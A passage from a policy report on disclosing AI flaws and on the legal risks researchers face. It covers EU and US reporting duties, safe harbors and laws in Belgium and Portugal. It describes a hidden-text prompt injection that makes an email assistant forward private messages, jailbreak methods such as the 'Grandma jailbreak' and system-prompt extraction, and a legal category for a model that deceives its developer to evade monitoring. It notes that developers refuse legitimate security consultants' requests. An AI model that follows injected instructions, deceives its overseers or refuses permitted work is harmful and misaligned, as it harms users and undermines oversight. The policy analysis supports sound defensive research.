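The duty began on September 11, 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms. It also covers products sold before December 2027, when most of the Act's other rules start, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the duty continues even after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for exploited vulnerabilities, but a customer complaint or news report can start the 24-hour deadline, as can an internal discovery.

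A researcher's demonstration of a vulnerability doesn't normally trigger the Act's duty to notify. Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, and the preamble excludes vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing. TechTarget notes that a vulnerability is also exempt if the manufacturer patches it before anyone exploits it.

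The Act covers installed software and the remote processing that such software needs to work, so it probably covers a company's chatbot app but may not cover a chatbot available only through a website. Flattery and biased answers aren't cybersecurity vulnerabilities in either product.

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

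- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, groups New York's law with California's in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) because the two laws use much the same wording and thresholds. New York's law applies only to developers with at least about $500 million in annual revenue. Disclose.io also lists Illinois and Connecticut among the states that have enacted similar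 laws.

California's law focuses on harm, but developers must also report some deception even if nobody gets hurt. The law excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, which is how outside researchers often find it. After seeing their results, a developer could look for the same behavior in ordinary use. If the developer found deception there that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the 15 days to report it would start.

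### One flaw under each law

Suppose a company sells an email assistant as an app in Europe and the United States. The assistant runs on the company's own model, which is large enough that all the rules on advanced models apply. A researcher finds that hidden text in an email makes the assistant forward the user's private messages, as in the prompt injection discussed earlier. The table assumes that the company has signed the EU code and learns of each event on the day it happens.

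| Day | Event | Cyber Resilience Act | EU code for general-purpose models | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researcher reports the flaw after testing it on their own accounts | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline |
| 20 | A customer complains, and the company's logs show an attacker using the same hidden text | Early warning by day 21, fuller notification by day 23 | Initial report by day 25, if this counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | No deadline |
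| 30 | The company releases a fix | Final report by day 44 | Updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident | No deadline |
| 45 | The attacker uses a password from a stolen email to do irreversible damage to a water utility | No new deadline unless this reveals another reportable event | Initial report on the damage by day 47 | No deadline unless the harm is catastrophic and of a kind the law covers |

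Article 73 doesn't appear in the table because an ordinary email assistant isn't a high-risk system. EU data protection law separately requires leaks of personal data to be reported, and that duty would probably apply from day 20.

For the first 19 days, the company knows that anyone who can send an email can steal its customers' messages, but none of these laws requires it to tell a government. The first deadline starts with the customer's complaint. Because of the researcher's report, the company knows what to look for in its logs. Without the report, it might have taken weeks to connect the complaint with the hidden text, and the 24 hours might have started later.

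A jailbreak that provides help with a biological weapon would trigger even fewer duties. Until someone used it to cause harm, the company would only have to update its Model Report, and only if the jailbreak undermined its safety argument. California and New York would require nothing before then, even though their laws are specifically about catastrophes.

### Where outsiders can report to a government

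A researcher whom a developer has ignored may want to go directly to a government. The AI Act offers ways to complain about companies that break its rules, but a company whose system has a flaw hasn't necessarily broken them. The European Commission runs one complaints channel for downstream providers, which are companies that build systems on another company's general-purpose model. The researcher who found the flaw couldn't use this channel, but in the earlier example of one flaw in five chatbots, the maker of E could use it to complain about D's developer if it believed the developer had broken the rules.

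Other people can complain to a national authority under Article 85. The European Union's AI Office can also act on these complaints when they concern systems it supervises, but it doesn't have to investigate each one.

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will let anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability to a national response team or ENISA, whether or not attackers have used it. This route will suit the email assistant's flaw much better than it will suit a biased hiring model. California's Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, but the email flaw would not qualify as one on any of the days in the table.

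No federal AI law gives outsiders a similar channel. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. None had become law by early December. The accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. According to Reuters, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. A regulator or auditor could choose to accept reports from the public, but these measures don't themselves give uninvited researchers a place to send them. Longpre and colleagues also cite the US AI Action Plan as a step toward mandatory incident reporting, but the plan is a policy document and imposes no duty on developers.

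### Requiring developers to report unfixed flaws

The main argument for going further is that incident reports arrive too late. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as the first purpose of incident reporting, so that authorities can spot dangerous patterns. But a report that a developer files after serious harm can only warn of the next incident. If the company had reported the email flaw on day 1, an agency could have asked whether other assistants had the same weakness and told government offices to turn the feature off.

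A duty to notify governments would also help people whose reports developers ignore. At present, a developer that ignores a serious report mostly risks bad publicity. If the law required it to pass the report on to the government, it would also risk a penalty.

One objection is that any central collection of unfixed flaws could be stolen. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, published on cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the Cyber Resilience Act, makes this point about the EU platform, which will often hold details of vulnerabilities before a patch exists. At least one attacker already knows about each exploited vulnerability on the platform. Leaking an unexploited one would do more damage, because it may be known only to the developer and a few researchers.

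Real leak rates are unknown, but CERT/CC uses a 1-in-1,000 chance per party as an illustration. At that rate, a report sent to ENISA and the response teams of all 27 EU countries would have a 1 − 0.999^28, or about 2.8%, chance of leaking. With 100 such reports, the chance of at least one leak would be about 94%.

Governments may also want to use the flaws themselves. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to its industry ministry within two days of learning of them, even if no one has exploited them. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, have argued that Chinese intelligence agencies gain access to these reports. Developers elsewhere would want strong legal limits on how government agencies could use their reports.

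Leaks are easier to guard against than misuse by the government itself. To limit leaks, a developer could notify a single agency and, as with early public notice of a jailbreak, describe the flaw without sharing the working prompts. The agency could ask for more if it needed to test the flaw or help other developers fix it.

A duty to report known flaws could also make developers less willing to look for them. A company could avoid having to report by testing less or making its reporting channel harder to find. Deadlines in existing laws also depend on what the company knows, but the exploitation and injuries they cover tend to come to light anyway, while an unexploited flaw may stay hidden if nobody looks for it. Lawmakers would therefore also have to require developers to keep a reporting channel open, and could state that reporting a flaw isn't an admission of fault, as the Commission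 does for incidents.

What triggers the duty to notify is just as important. If developers had to forward every report, agencies would be overwhelmed by junk reports, as bug bounties have been. If the duty covered only confirmed flaws, a developer could avoid it by never finishing its checks. A workable rule could require developers to report severe flaws once they confirm them, along with any credible report of a severe flaw that they haven't confirmed or rejected within, say, 15 days. For jailbreaks, it would make sense to report each new method once, not every variation.

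## Legal risks for people who test AI systems

To find a flaw, a researcher often has to make an AI system do something its developer forbids. The developer can close the researcher's account the same day and may also be able to sue. For some kinds of testing, a prosecutor could bring criminal charges. US law matters most because it governs many of the leading developers, but researchers elsewhere also have to follow their own countries' laws.

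| Source of risk | What it covers | Who can act | How certain the risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Any use the developer prohibits, often including jailbreaks | The developer | Developers have suspended accounts, but a lawsuit is much less certain |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Access without authorization, and damage to computers | Federal prosecutors, and companies that suffer a loss | Clear for stolen passwords, disputed for prompts |
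| Section 1201 of the copyright statute | Bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works | Companies, and prosecutors if the violation is willful and for profit | Low for ordinary prompting, higher for breaking encryption or login systems |
| Privacy law | Collecting or exposing other people's data | Regulators, and sometimes the people affected | Depends on the country and the data |
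| Law on child sexual abuse material | Making, possessing or sending it | Prosecutors | High, even for research |

### Terms of service and account suspensions

An AI developer's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models. The terms of service make that list part of a contract, so the developer can close the account of someone who breaks the rules or sue them.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They listed all but Cohere as prohibiting jailbreaks and similar testing in their terms. They also knew of researchers who had lost accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work, but withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They found an appeals process only at OpenAI,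 Inflection and Midjourney.

In one public case, the artist Reid Southen and the AI critic Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Midjourney banned Southen after he first reported his results. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. It also added a warning to its terms that people who tried to violate others' intellectual property rights could face legal action.

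An account suspension can end a study halfway through and prevent the researcher from testing the developer's fix. It can also interrupt unrelated work that depends on the same account. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing models with downloadable weights, which is one reason much of the early testing concentrated on Meta's Llama models.

A lawsuit based only on a breach of the terms of service is less likely to be worthwhile for a developer. To recover damages for breach of contract, a company generally has to show that the breach cost it money, and a few thousand prompts that the researcher paid for would cost it little.

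In 2024 several developers had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved sole discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Researchers couldn't rely much on these promises, because the company that might sue would also decide whether its promise applied. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, although Longpre and colleagues still found the safe harbor's scope ambiguous.

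Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief based on the same seven-company review, still described none of the companies as offering comprehensive protection. Since then, developers have invited more kinds of testing. OpenAI opened its safety bounty in March 2026, and Anthropic now lets anyone report jailbreaks that get hacking help from Fable 5. These programs permit some work that the 2024 terms prohibited, but they usually don't cover research on bias or flattery. Judging from Piao and colleagues' figures, only about a fifth of AI vendors offer any safe harbor.

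### "Authorization" after *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. Its central provision makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Companies can also sue over some violations.

For years, courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's rules was enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that testing a service in ways its terms prohibit could be a violation.

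The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database. His job gave him access to the database, and the Court decided that using it for an improper purpose did not exceed that access. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* explains the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test: liability depends on whether the computer system, or the area within it that the person entered, was off limits to them.

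By this reasoning, someone with a valid chatbot account who asks a question the terms forbid seems to be in much the same position as Van Buren. They are allowed to access the chatbot, and the terms restrict only what they do with that access. The risk is therefore lower than it seemed in 2020. But the Court left open whether only technical barriers can limit access or whether contracts can too.

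Returning after a ban is riskier because the developer has withdrawn all permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorization when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. That decision came before *Van Buren*, but a developer could still cite it against a researcher who opened a second account.

The 2020 paper also discusses a separate part of the CFAA that covers damage to computers, which can include making a service unavailable. Flesch could show that ChatGPT would accept thousands of web links by pointing them at a server he controlled. If he had directed the full volume of traffic at someone else's website, he could have faced liability even if he had the right to use ChatGPT.

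### Whether a prompt can be hacking

*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) examines how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to different kinds of prompt injection. The type matters because some prompts only change a chatbot's replies to the person using it, while others access another person's data.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that it is a stretch to call the first kind hacking. In its example, a model refuses to write a password-cracking tool but might write one if the user tells it that it is teaching a cybersecurity class and asks for an example. The user has only asked a question that the model answered, without stealing a password or breaking through a restriction in the code. Using the tool to break into another website might violate the Act, but the violation would then be the break-in.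 The paper finds the hacking argument similarly weak when someone retrains a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, because the developer has already given that person the whole model.

The opposite view, presented in a Lawfare article, is that a model's safeguards are a code-based restriction, so bypassing them through prompt injection is access without authorization. On this view, a refusal blocks access to something the developer has put off limits, and a clever prompt gets the user past that block.

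The disagreement is mainly about whether a refusal works like a gate. Under the Supreme Court's test, a person either can or cannot enter, but a model may refuse a request one day and answer it the next. Kang and colleagues, whose study the U.S. Copyright Office cites, found that OpenAI's filters failed on phishing-related content 60% of the time when nobody was trying to evade them. If users often get through by accident, it is hard to say that the developer had closed that area to them. The argument for liability is stronger when a prompt makes a chatbot reveal another customer's records or run commands on the developer's server, because ordinary users can't enter those areas at all.

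The test also works badly for some harmful attacks. In an indirect prompt injection, such as the hidden text in the email assistant example, the attacker never passes through a gate. As Cornell Policy Review points out, the instructions are in the attacker's own content. The email assistant attack could therefore be a difficult case under *Van Buren*, although it does far more harm than getting a chatbot to explain password cracking to one user.

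Fraud laws are a further risk because many tests involve lying to a model. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) cites the "Grandma jailbreak", in which the user invents a story about a grandmother to get around a model's restrictions. Testing a hiring model with invented applicants also involves false statements. Fraud charges usually require an attempt to obtain money or property by deception, so a researcher who seeks neither should be at much lower risk than someone who uses a false identity to get free access.

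### The Justice Department's charging policy

On May 19, 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. It defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results primarily to promote security or safety. According to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Issues New Policy on CFAA Prosecutions*, prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charges.

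Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* reports that the policy also rules out charges in several situations related to *Van Buren*. One is creating fictional accounts on a hiring website in breach of its terms. Someone testing a hiring model for bias might do something similar.

The policy still appears to be in force. The department has archived its announcement, but in August 2026 disclose.io quoted the policy as current in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*.

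The policy states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so if prosecutors charged a researcher anyway, the researcher could not get the case dismissed by citing it. It also doesn't stop companies from suing, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer crime laws. The department could withdraw the policy without Congress's approval.

The protection for research also covers only security flaws and vulnerabilities. A researcher who makes an email assistant leak messages has a strong claim to it, but the claim is weaker for someone who shows that a chatbot flatters users into stopping their medicine, because no security property has failed. After the Copyright Office's 2024 decision, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reported that the department was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws. The policy that disclose.io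 quoted almost two years later still referred to security research.

Prosecutors also judge good faith after the event. A company that accuses a researcher of blackmail, as Eurostar's security executive did, is in effect denying that the research was in good faith. Emails in which the researcher asked for a fix and never mentioned payment would help answer that accusation.

### The Copyright Office's 2024 decision

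Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption covers good-faith security research, but it gives no protection under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

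For the 2024 round, a petitioner named Jonathan Weiss requested an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and a group of academics supported him and asked for wider coverage, including discrimination, toxicity and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents called the proposal too broad. Two DVD and Blu-ray copy-protection bodies feared that it would extend to disc players with AI features.

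The Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Library of Congress (2024) adopted her recommendations from October 28 of that year. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably fair use. She refused because the researchers' usual methods didn't seem to violate Section 1201 in the first place:

| Method | Register's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | Not a violation | The researcher logs in with valid credentials, and most district courts don't regard that as bypassing a control |
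| Spacing out requests or changing internet addresses to avoid rate limits | Probably not a violation | A rate limit doesn't require a user to supply anything to get access, and spacing out requests complies with it |
| Jailbreak prompts | Probably not a violation | The system processes them like other prompts, and an almost infinite variety of prompts can get past the safeguards |
| Fine-tuning (further training) that weakens safeguards | Probably not a violation | The safeguards don't effectively control access, and harmless fine-tuning can also weaken them |
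| Hacking a login system | Could be a violation | A password check is a standard example of an access control |

She also worried that an exemption could do harm by implying that anyone outside its terms was breaking the law.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that comments on proposed exemptions, supported this one. It agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits, but disagreed about using jailbreaks to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. NTIA argued that this would bypass a technical measure if the developer had trained the model not to reveal the prompt. NTIA also wanted the existing security exemption to cover some biased or discriminatory outputs, but the Register declined to interpret it that way.

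The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law considers the reasoning good news for researchers, who could cite it if a developer threatened them under Section 1201. The center isn't neutral, since its Hacking Policy Council had asked the Copyright Office for this clarification. The center also warns that bypassing encryption or digital locks for AI research that isn't about security probably remains illegal.

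The decision gives researchers less certainty than an exemption would have. The Register called several of her conclusions likely rather than certain, and a court could reach different ones. She also considered only AI services that run on a developer's servers and expressly did not approve of opening new accounts after a ban. A method that is safe under Section 1201 can still breach a contract or lead to a CFAA claim.

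In the next round, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office sorted the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes on October 28, 2026, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The overview doesn't list every class or show whether any covers AI research. Supporters must submit evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027; replies are due by March 22. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption should continue until October 2030.

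### Other people's data

Someone who tests a model for leaks may end up holding personal information, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses that the model memorized from its training data. EU data protection law applies to people who store or analyze such information, unless they do so for purely personal reasons. The law relaxes some rules for scientific research but does not exempt researchers altogether. Regulators can impose fines, and the people whose data is involved can claim compensation.

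The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so the risk depends on state law and on narrower federal laws, including one that prohibits unauthorized access to other people's stored messages. In the email assistant example, the researcher avoids most of the danger by attacking only test accounts. If the researcher sends the hidden text to a stranger to see whether it works on an ordinary user, the researcher receives messages without the consent of the stranger or the people who wrote to them.

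A complete log is the best evidence of a flaw, but sending it to a dozen organizations also gives them any personal data it contains. Researchers can reduce this risk by sending the full log only to the developer and giving everyone else a version with the personal details removed.

### Illegal images

Well-meaning testers have the least legal protection when a test involves child sexual abuse material. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess such images, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from images of a real child. Longpre and colleagues warn that in some jurisdictions it can be illegal to knowingly ask a model for certain content, even in a safety test. A developer's safe harbor doesn't remove this risk, because a company's promise not to sue doesn't prevent the state from prosecuting.

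Federal law provides a narrow defense for someone who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. This could help a researcher who came across an image by accident while testing for something else. It would be little help to one who wanted to measure how often an image generator produces such material, because that requires making many deliberate requests and recording the results. Those records could be evidence of a crime, even though similar records would strengthen a report about bias or unsafe medical answers.

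### Ten state AI bills

Newer AI laws have done little to reduce these risks. A disclose.io review examined ten bills on advanced AI from seven states, and four of the bills had become law by August 2026. The ten bills don't regulate researchers or make them liable for anything, but they also don't include a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses an AI model.

disclose.io is mainly concerned about people who use AI as a tool, such as a consultant who asks a model to help search a client's network for weaknesses with the client's permission. Many of the bills require developers to plan for the risk that their models will contribute to cyberattacks. A developer that can't tell the consultant from a criminal then has one more reason to refuse both.

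The wording of the bills affects how easily a developer could make that mistake. A Michigan bill covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and doesn't address whether the owner of the target system gave permission. California's law covers attacks by a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. That excludes a test in which a consultant directs each step, but could include a permitted test that an AI agent carries out on its own. Connecticut avoids the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorization or beyond what the owner has granted.

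Ordinary security tests don't cause anything close to the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that these bills address. But developers can't wait for such damage to occur, so they restrict the abilities that might lead to it. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* calls this effect on researchers an inference and acknowledges that AI companies were refusing requests involving these abilities before any of the bills existed. disclose.io was still asking researchers blocked by these filters to get in touch, so the argument is based on how developers are likely to respond rather than on documented cases.

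### Whether the risks deter research

When people avoid lawful activity because they fear the consequences, lawyers call this a chilling effect. The effect is hard to measure because researchers seldom publish papers about experiments they decided not to run.

Longpre and colleagues report, based on informal discussions, that researchers sometimes test milder attacks than they would like, or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. They acknowledge that these discussions left out people who had avoided safety research altogether. According to Stanford HAI, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbor. The signatures show that the concern is widespread, but they can't be used to estimate how many studies it has stopped.

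The Register and NTIA read much the same testimony and reached opposite conclusions. NTIA accepted researchers' statements that Section 1201 deterred them even apart from the risk of losing their accounts. The Register considered the statements too vague, because nobody had named a study that the law had stopped. She also pointed to many published studies in which researchers had tested commercial models without apparent trouble. Those studies show that much testing goes ahead, but they don't include studies that researchers abandoned.

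She was also addressing only whether Section 1201 deterred people. The clearest example of deterrence in the record involves account suspensions instead. In *MasterKey*, Deng and colleagues tested jailbreaks on several chatbots but left Baidu's Ernie out of the main experiment, because it was designed mainly for Chinese and Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks. They ran only a smaller experiment on Ernie because of the limits on use and the risk of suspension. Baidu's enforcement therefore reduced what the researchers could learn, although they didn't say that they feared a lawsuit.

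There is less evidence of legal action against people who test AI systems. Longpre and colleagues give one example from generative AI, the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking. This shows that a developer may describe unwelcome testing as hacking, but OpenAI did so in its own defense, against a large company that had sued it. The Register of Copyrights found no sign that AI companies had used Section 1201 to deter the kind of research she was considering.

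Researchers still have reason to worry, because other technology companies have made claims against security researchers under the CFAA and sent cease-and-desist letters to people who study social media. Even a small chance of a lawsuit can outweigh the reward for reporting a flaw. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1-in-500 chance of a lawsuit that would cost $200,000 to defend. The expected cost is $400, more than the $250 that GitHub's public program pays for a low-severity bug. A university or a large security company could afford to defend the lawsuit, but a nurse who had noticed wrong doses in a chatbot's answers probably could not.

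## Joining legal protection to the disclosure process

A researcher who can't afford to defend a lawsuit needs some assurance, before testing begins, that no lawsuit will follow. Companies, prosecutors and legislatures can each give only part of that assurance.

| Form of protection | Whom it binds | What it can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to sue | The developer that makes it | Waives the developer's claims under contract, hacking and copyright law | Criminal charges and claims by other companies |
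| Promise not to suspend accounts | The developer that makes it | Lets the researcher finish the study and retest the fix | Lawsuits and criminal charges |
| Shared industry text | Each company that adopts it | Gives researchers the same terms at many companies | Every company that hasn't adopted it |
| Prosecutor's policy | Prosecutors in one department | Makes criminal charges unlikely | Civil lawsuits, other prosecutors and a change of policy |
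| Statute | Prosecutors and courts, and companies if it covers civil claims | Can make the testing lawful | Conduct outside its terms and the laws of other countries |

A researcher needs the developer to promise both not to sue and not to close the researcher's account. Either promise alone leaves the developer free to take the other action, and closing an account doesn't require going to court.

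When companies use the same safe harbor text, researchers don't have to interpret a different policy at each one. disclose.io has offered such a text for years. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools* page describes a safe harbor framework that lawyers have reviewed and a tool that generates disclosure policies for organizations. Each company still makes its own promise of legal protection, so researchers have to check that it has adopted the text.

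### Two safe harbors for AI research

In their 2024 paper on safe harbors, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to make two voluntary commitments, one legal and one technical. Both would cover research into any flaw, including answers that the developer's usage policy prohibits. Cohere already allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if the tester disclosed the results properly, but it made no explicit legal promise, according to Longpre and colleagues' summary of the proposal.

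Under the legal safe harbor, the developer promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It also agrees to:

- treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and similar state laws
- make no claim under Section 1201 for bypassing technical protections
- waive any terms of use that would prohibit the research, for that research only
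- make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues

The word "authorized" matters because the main offense in the CFAA depends on a lack of authorization. A company that has publicly authorized jailbreak testing would find it hard to argue later that a tester's jailbreak was hacking. A prosecutor would probably find it harder too, although the company's promise doesn't bind the government.

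The technical safe harbor commits a developer to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. The developer would not restrict research to prevent results that might hurt its interests, and it would restore any account it had suspended by mistake. This commitment is harder to keep than a promise not to sue. A company can investigate for months before suing, but its automated filters may have to classify a suspicious prompt in seconds, and a researcher and a criminal may send the same prompt.

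Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. In the first, universities or nonprofit organizations decide who gets research access. Each organization has its own access keys and is responsible for any misuse, which the developer can trace through the keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues warn that this would help little if developers chose only a few partners or excluded their critics.

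In the second, the developer suspends accounts as usual but lets researchers appeal, and must explain its decision within a set time. Developers might accept this more readily because they would keep control over access. Longpre and colleagues would ideally have outsiders review the process. A researcher could still lose several weeks of a study while waiting for the decision.

In return for legal protection, researchers must test only systems that are in scope, avoid disrupting services, report promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they encounter other people's data, they must stop testing, report it immediately and delete their copies.

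### HackerOne's AI framework

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, published on January 20, 2026, covers much of the legal half of this proposal. HackerOne customers that adopt this standard text promise to exempt good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis". They also promise not to sue researchers or report them, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else takes legal action, they will take steps to make the researcher's good faith known if the researcher asks.

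The definition of good-faith AI research closely follows the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research, but it covers tests for a "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so someone who studies flattery or bias can qualify. The requirements about avoiding harm and using the results for safety stay the same. Researchers may be disqualified for demanding payment before revealing a flaw, taking sensitive data, or copying the system to build a competing product.

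HackerOne had asked the Justice Department to explain how its charging policy applies to AI. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, quotes the company's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, as saying the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Without further guidance, HackerOne wanted companies to provide the protection themselves.

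The text offers weaker protection against account suspensions than the 2024 proposal. A company that has waived the relevant terms has less reason to close an account for breaking them, but the text contains no promise to keep accounts open, hear appeals or restore access.

It also covers only research "reported to us while this program is active". Someone who tests a chatbot for bias and finds none has no flaw to report. Unless they send in the negative result, they might have no protection for prompts that would have been protected if they had revealed a problem. A company could also close its program after the tests but before the report arrives. A better condition would protect all testing done while the program was open, and require a report only if the researcher found a flaw.

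HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide recommends that protection apply by default, because if it depends on terms that people accept when they submit a report, it is unclear whether their earlier work is covered. The guide also says that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and should not withdraw protection retroactively. The short AI statement contains none of these principles. In a dispute, a researcher could cite the guide as evidence of what the company meant, but the company could reply that it had promised only what was in the statement.

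### Which companies have adopted it

HackerOne switches on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. A company that opts in gets a badge on its program page and can't switch the protection off without going through HackerOne. Opting in doesn't change which systems the program covers, so a company could adopt the AI safe harbor and still exclude its chatbot.

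HackerOne doesn't appear to have published a list or count of organizations that have adopted its AI safe harbor. Its announcement (HackerOne, 2026) lists Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and others as customers, but doesn't identify them as adopters. A May 2026 record of Anthropic's old disclosure program, which closed that month, marks the security safe harbor as adopted and leaves the entry for the AI safe harbor empty. The record doesn't show what protection Anthropic's bug bounty offers.

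Companies have some reasons to adopt the text. According to HackerOne, a clear statement that testing is authorized may help a company show that a researcher's access to data wasn't a breach it had to report under some privacy laws. Researchers may also prefer programs with the badge. But many developers now get plenty of reports already, so they gain little from attracting more.

### Conditions that fit AI research

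Legal protection can support the disclosure process if it depends on following that process. A researcher who limits harm, reports promptly and waits for an agreed period then has more protection than one who doesn't. Security policies already contain such conditions, but some need changes for AI.

Many policies limit testing to the minimum needed. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as Johnson quotes it, allows only actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a potential vulnerability exists. A single demonstration may be enough to prove a software flaw, but proving that a chatbot gives too many unsafe medical answers may take several hundred questions, because a smaller sample would not show that the rate was above the developer's limit. A company could call that many questions excessive, and then reject a smaller study for lack of evidence. A policy should therefore set the minimum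 according to the claim the researcher is trying to prove.

The duty to stop when personal data appears is also hard to apply to research on memorized training data. In 2023, a team got ChatGPT to reveal more than ten thousand examples of such data. If one of the first had contained a stranger's phone number, a strict rule would have ended the study before anyone knew how widespread the problem was. A developer could instead let researchers continue under agreed limits. For example, software could count the memorized passages and remove names and numbers before anyone reads them. The researchers would still have to comply with privacy law.

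Policies differ on whom testing must not harm, and the difference affects publication. HackerOne's text requires testing to avoid harm to individuals or the public. IBM's safe harbor policy for security research (IBM, 2025) requires it to avoid harm to individuals, the public "and IBM". A crashed server would clearly count as harm to the company, but bad publicity from an accurate report shouldn't, and a policy that protects the company from harm should explicitly exclude such publicity.

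Prompt reporting is the easiest condition to meet, provided the policy specifies when the reporting period starts. A researcher who sees one strange answer may not know for weeks whether it is part of a pattern. The period should start when the researcher has enough evidence to file a credible report, with an exception for flaws that could cause serious harm immediately.

### Laws that make immunity depend on reporting

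Belgium and Portugal have written conditions like these into law for security research. Both exempt people from criminal liability if they look for vulnerabilities in good faith and report what they find. These laws protect researchers more than the US Justice Department's policy does, because a defendant can rely on a statute in court.

Belgium's law of April 26, 2024, which puts the EU's NIS 2 Directive into effect, replaced a similar rule from 2023. As enacted, it protects people who report a vulnerability if they did not intend to defraud or cause harm and did no more than was necessary and proportionate to confirm that it existed. They must send a short notice within 24 hours of discovering a potential vulnerability, and a full report within 72 hours. Both go to the organization responsible for the system and to the national response team, which is part of the Centre for Cybersecurity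 Belgium. The reporter may not publish without the response team's agreement.

In December 2025, Portugal added an exemption for security researchers to its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025. The exemption covers illegal access and illegal interception. The researcher's only aim must be to find vulnerabilities and improve security by disclosing them, without seeking financial gain beyond normal professional pay. The researcher must immediately tell the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center, and has ten days after the vulnerability is fixed to delete any data obtained. The law also rules out methods such as denial-of-service attacks, phishing, social engineering and stealing passwords.

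| Condition | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No intent to defraud or harm | Only to find vulnerabilities and improve security |
| Testing | Necessary and proportionate | Necessary and proportionate, with some methods banned |
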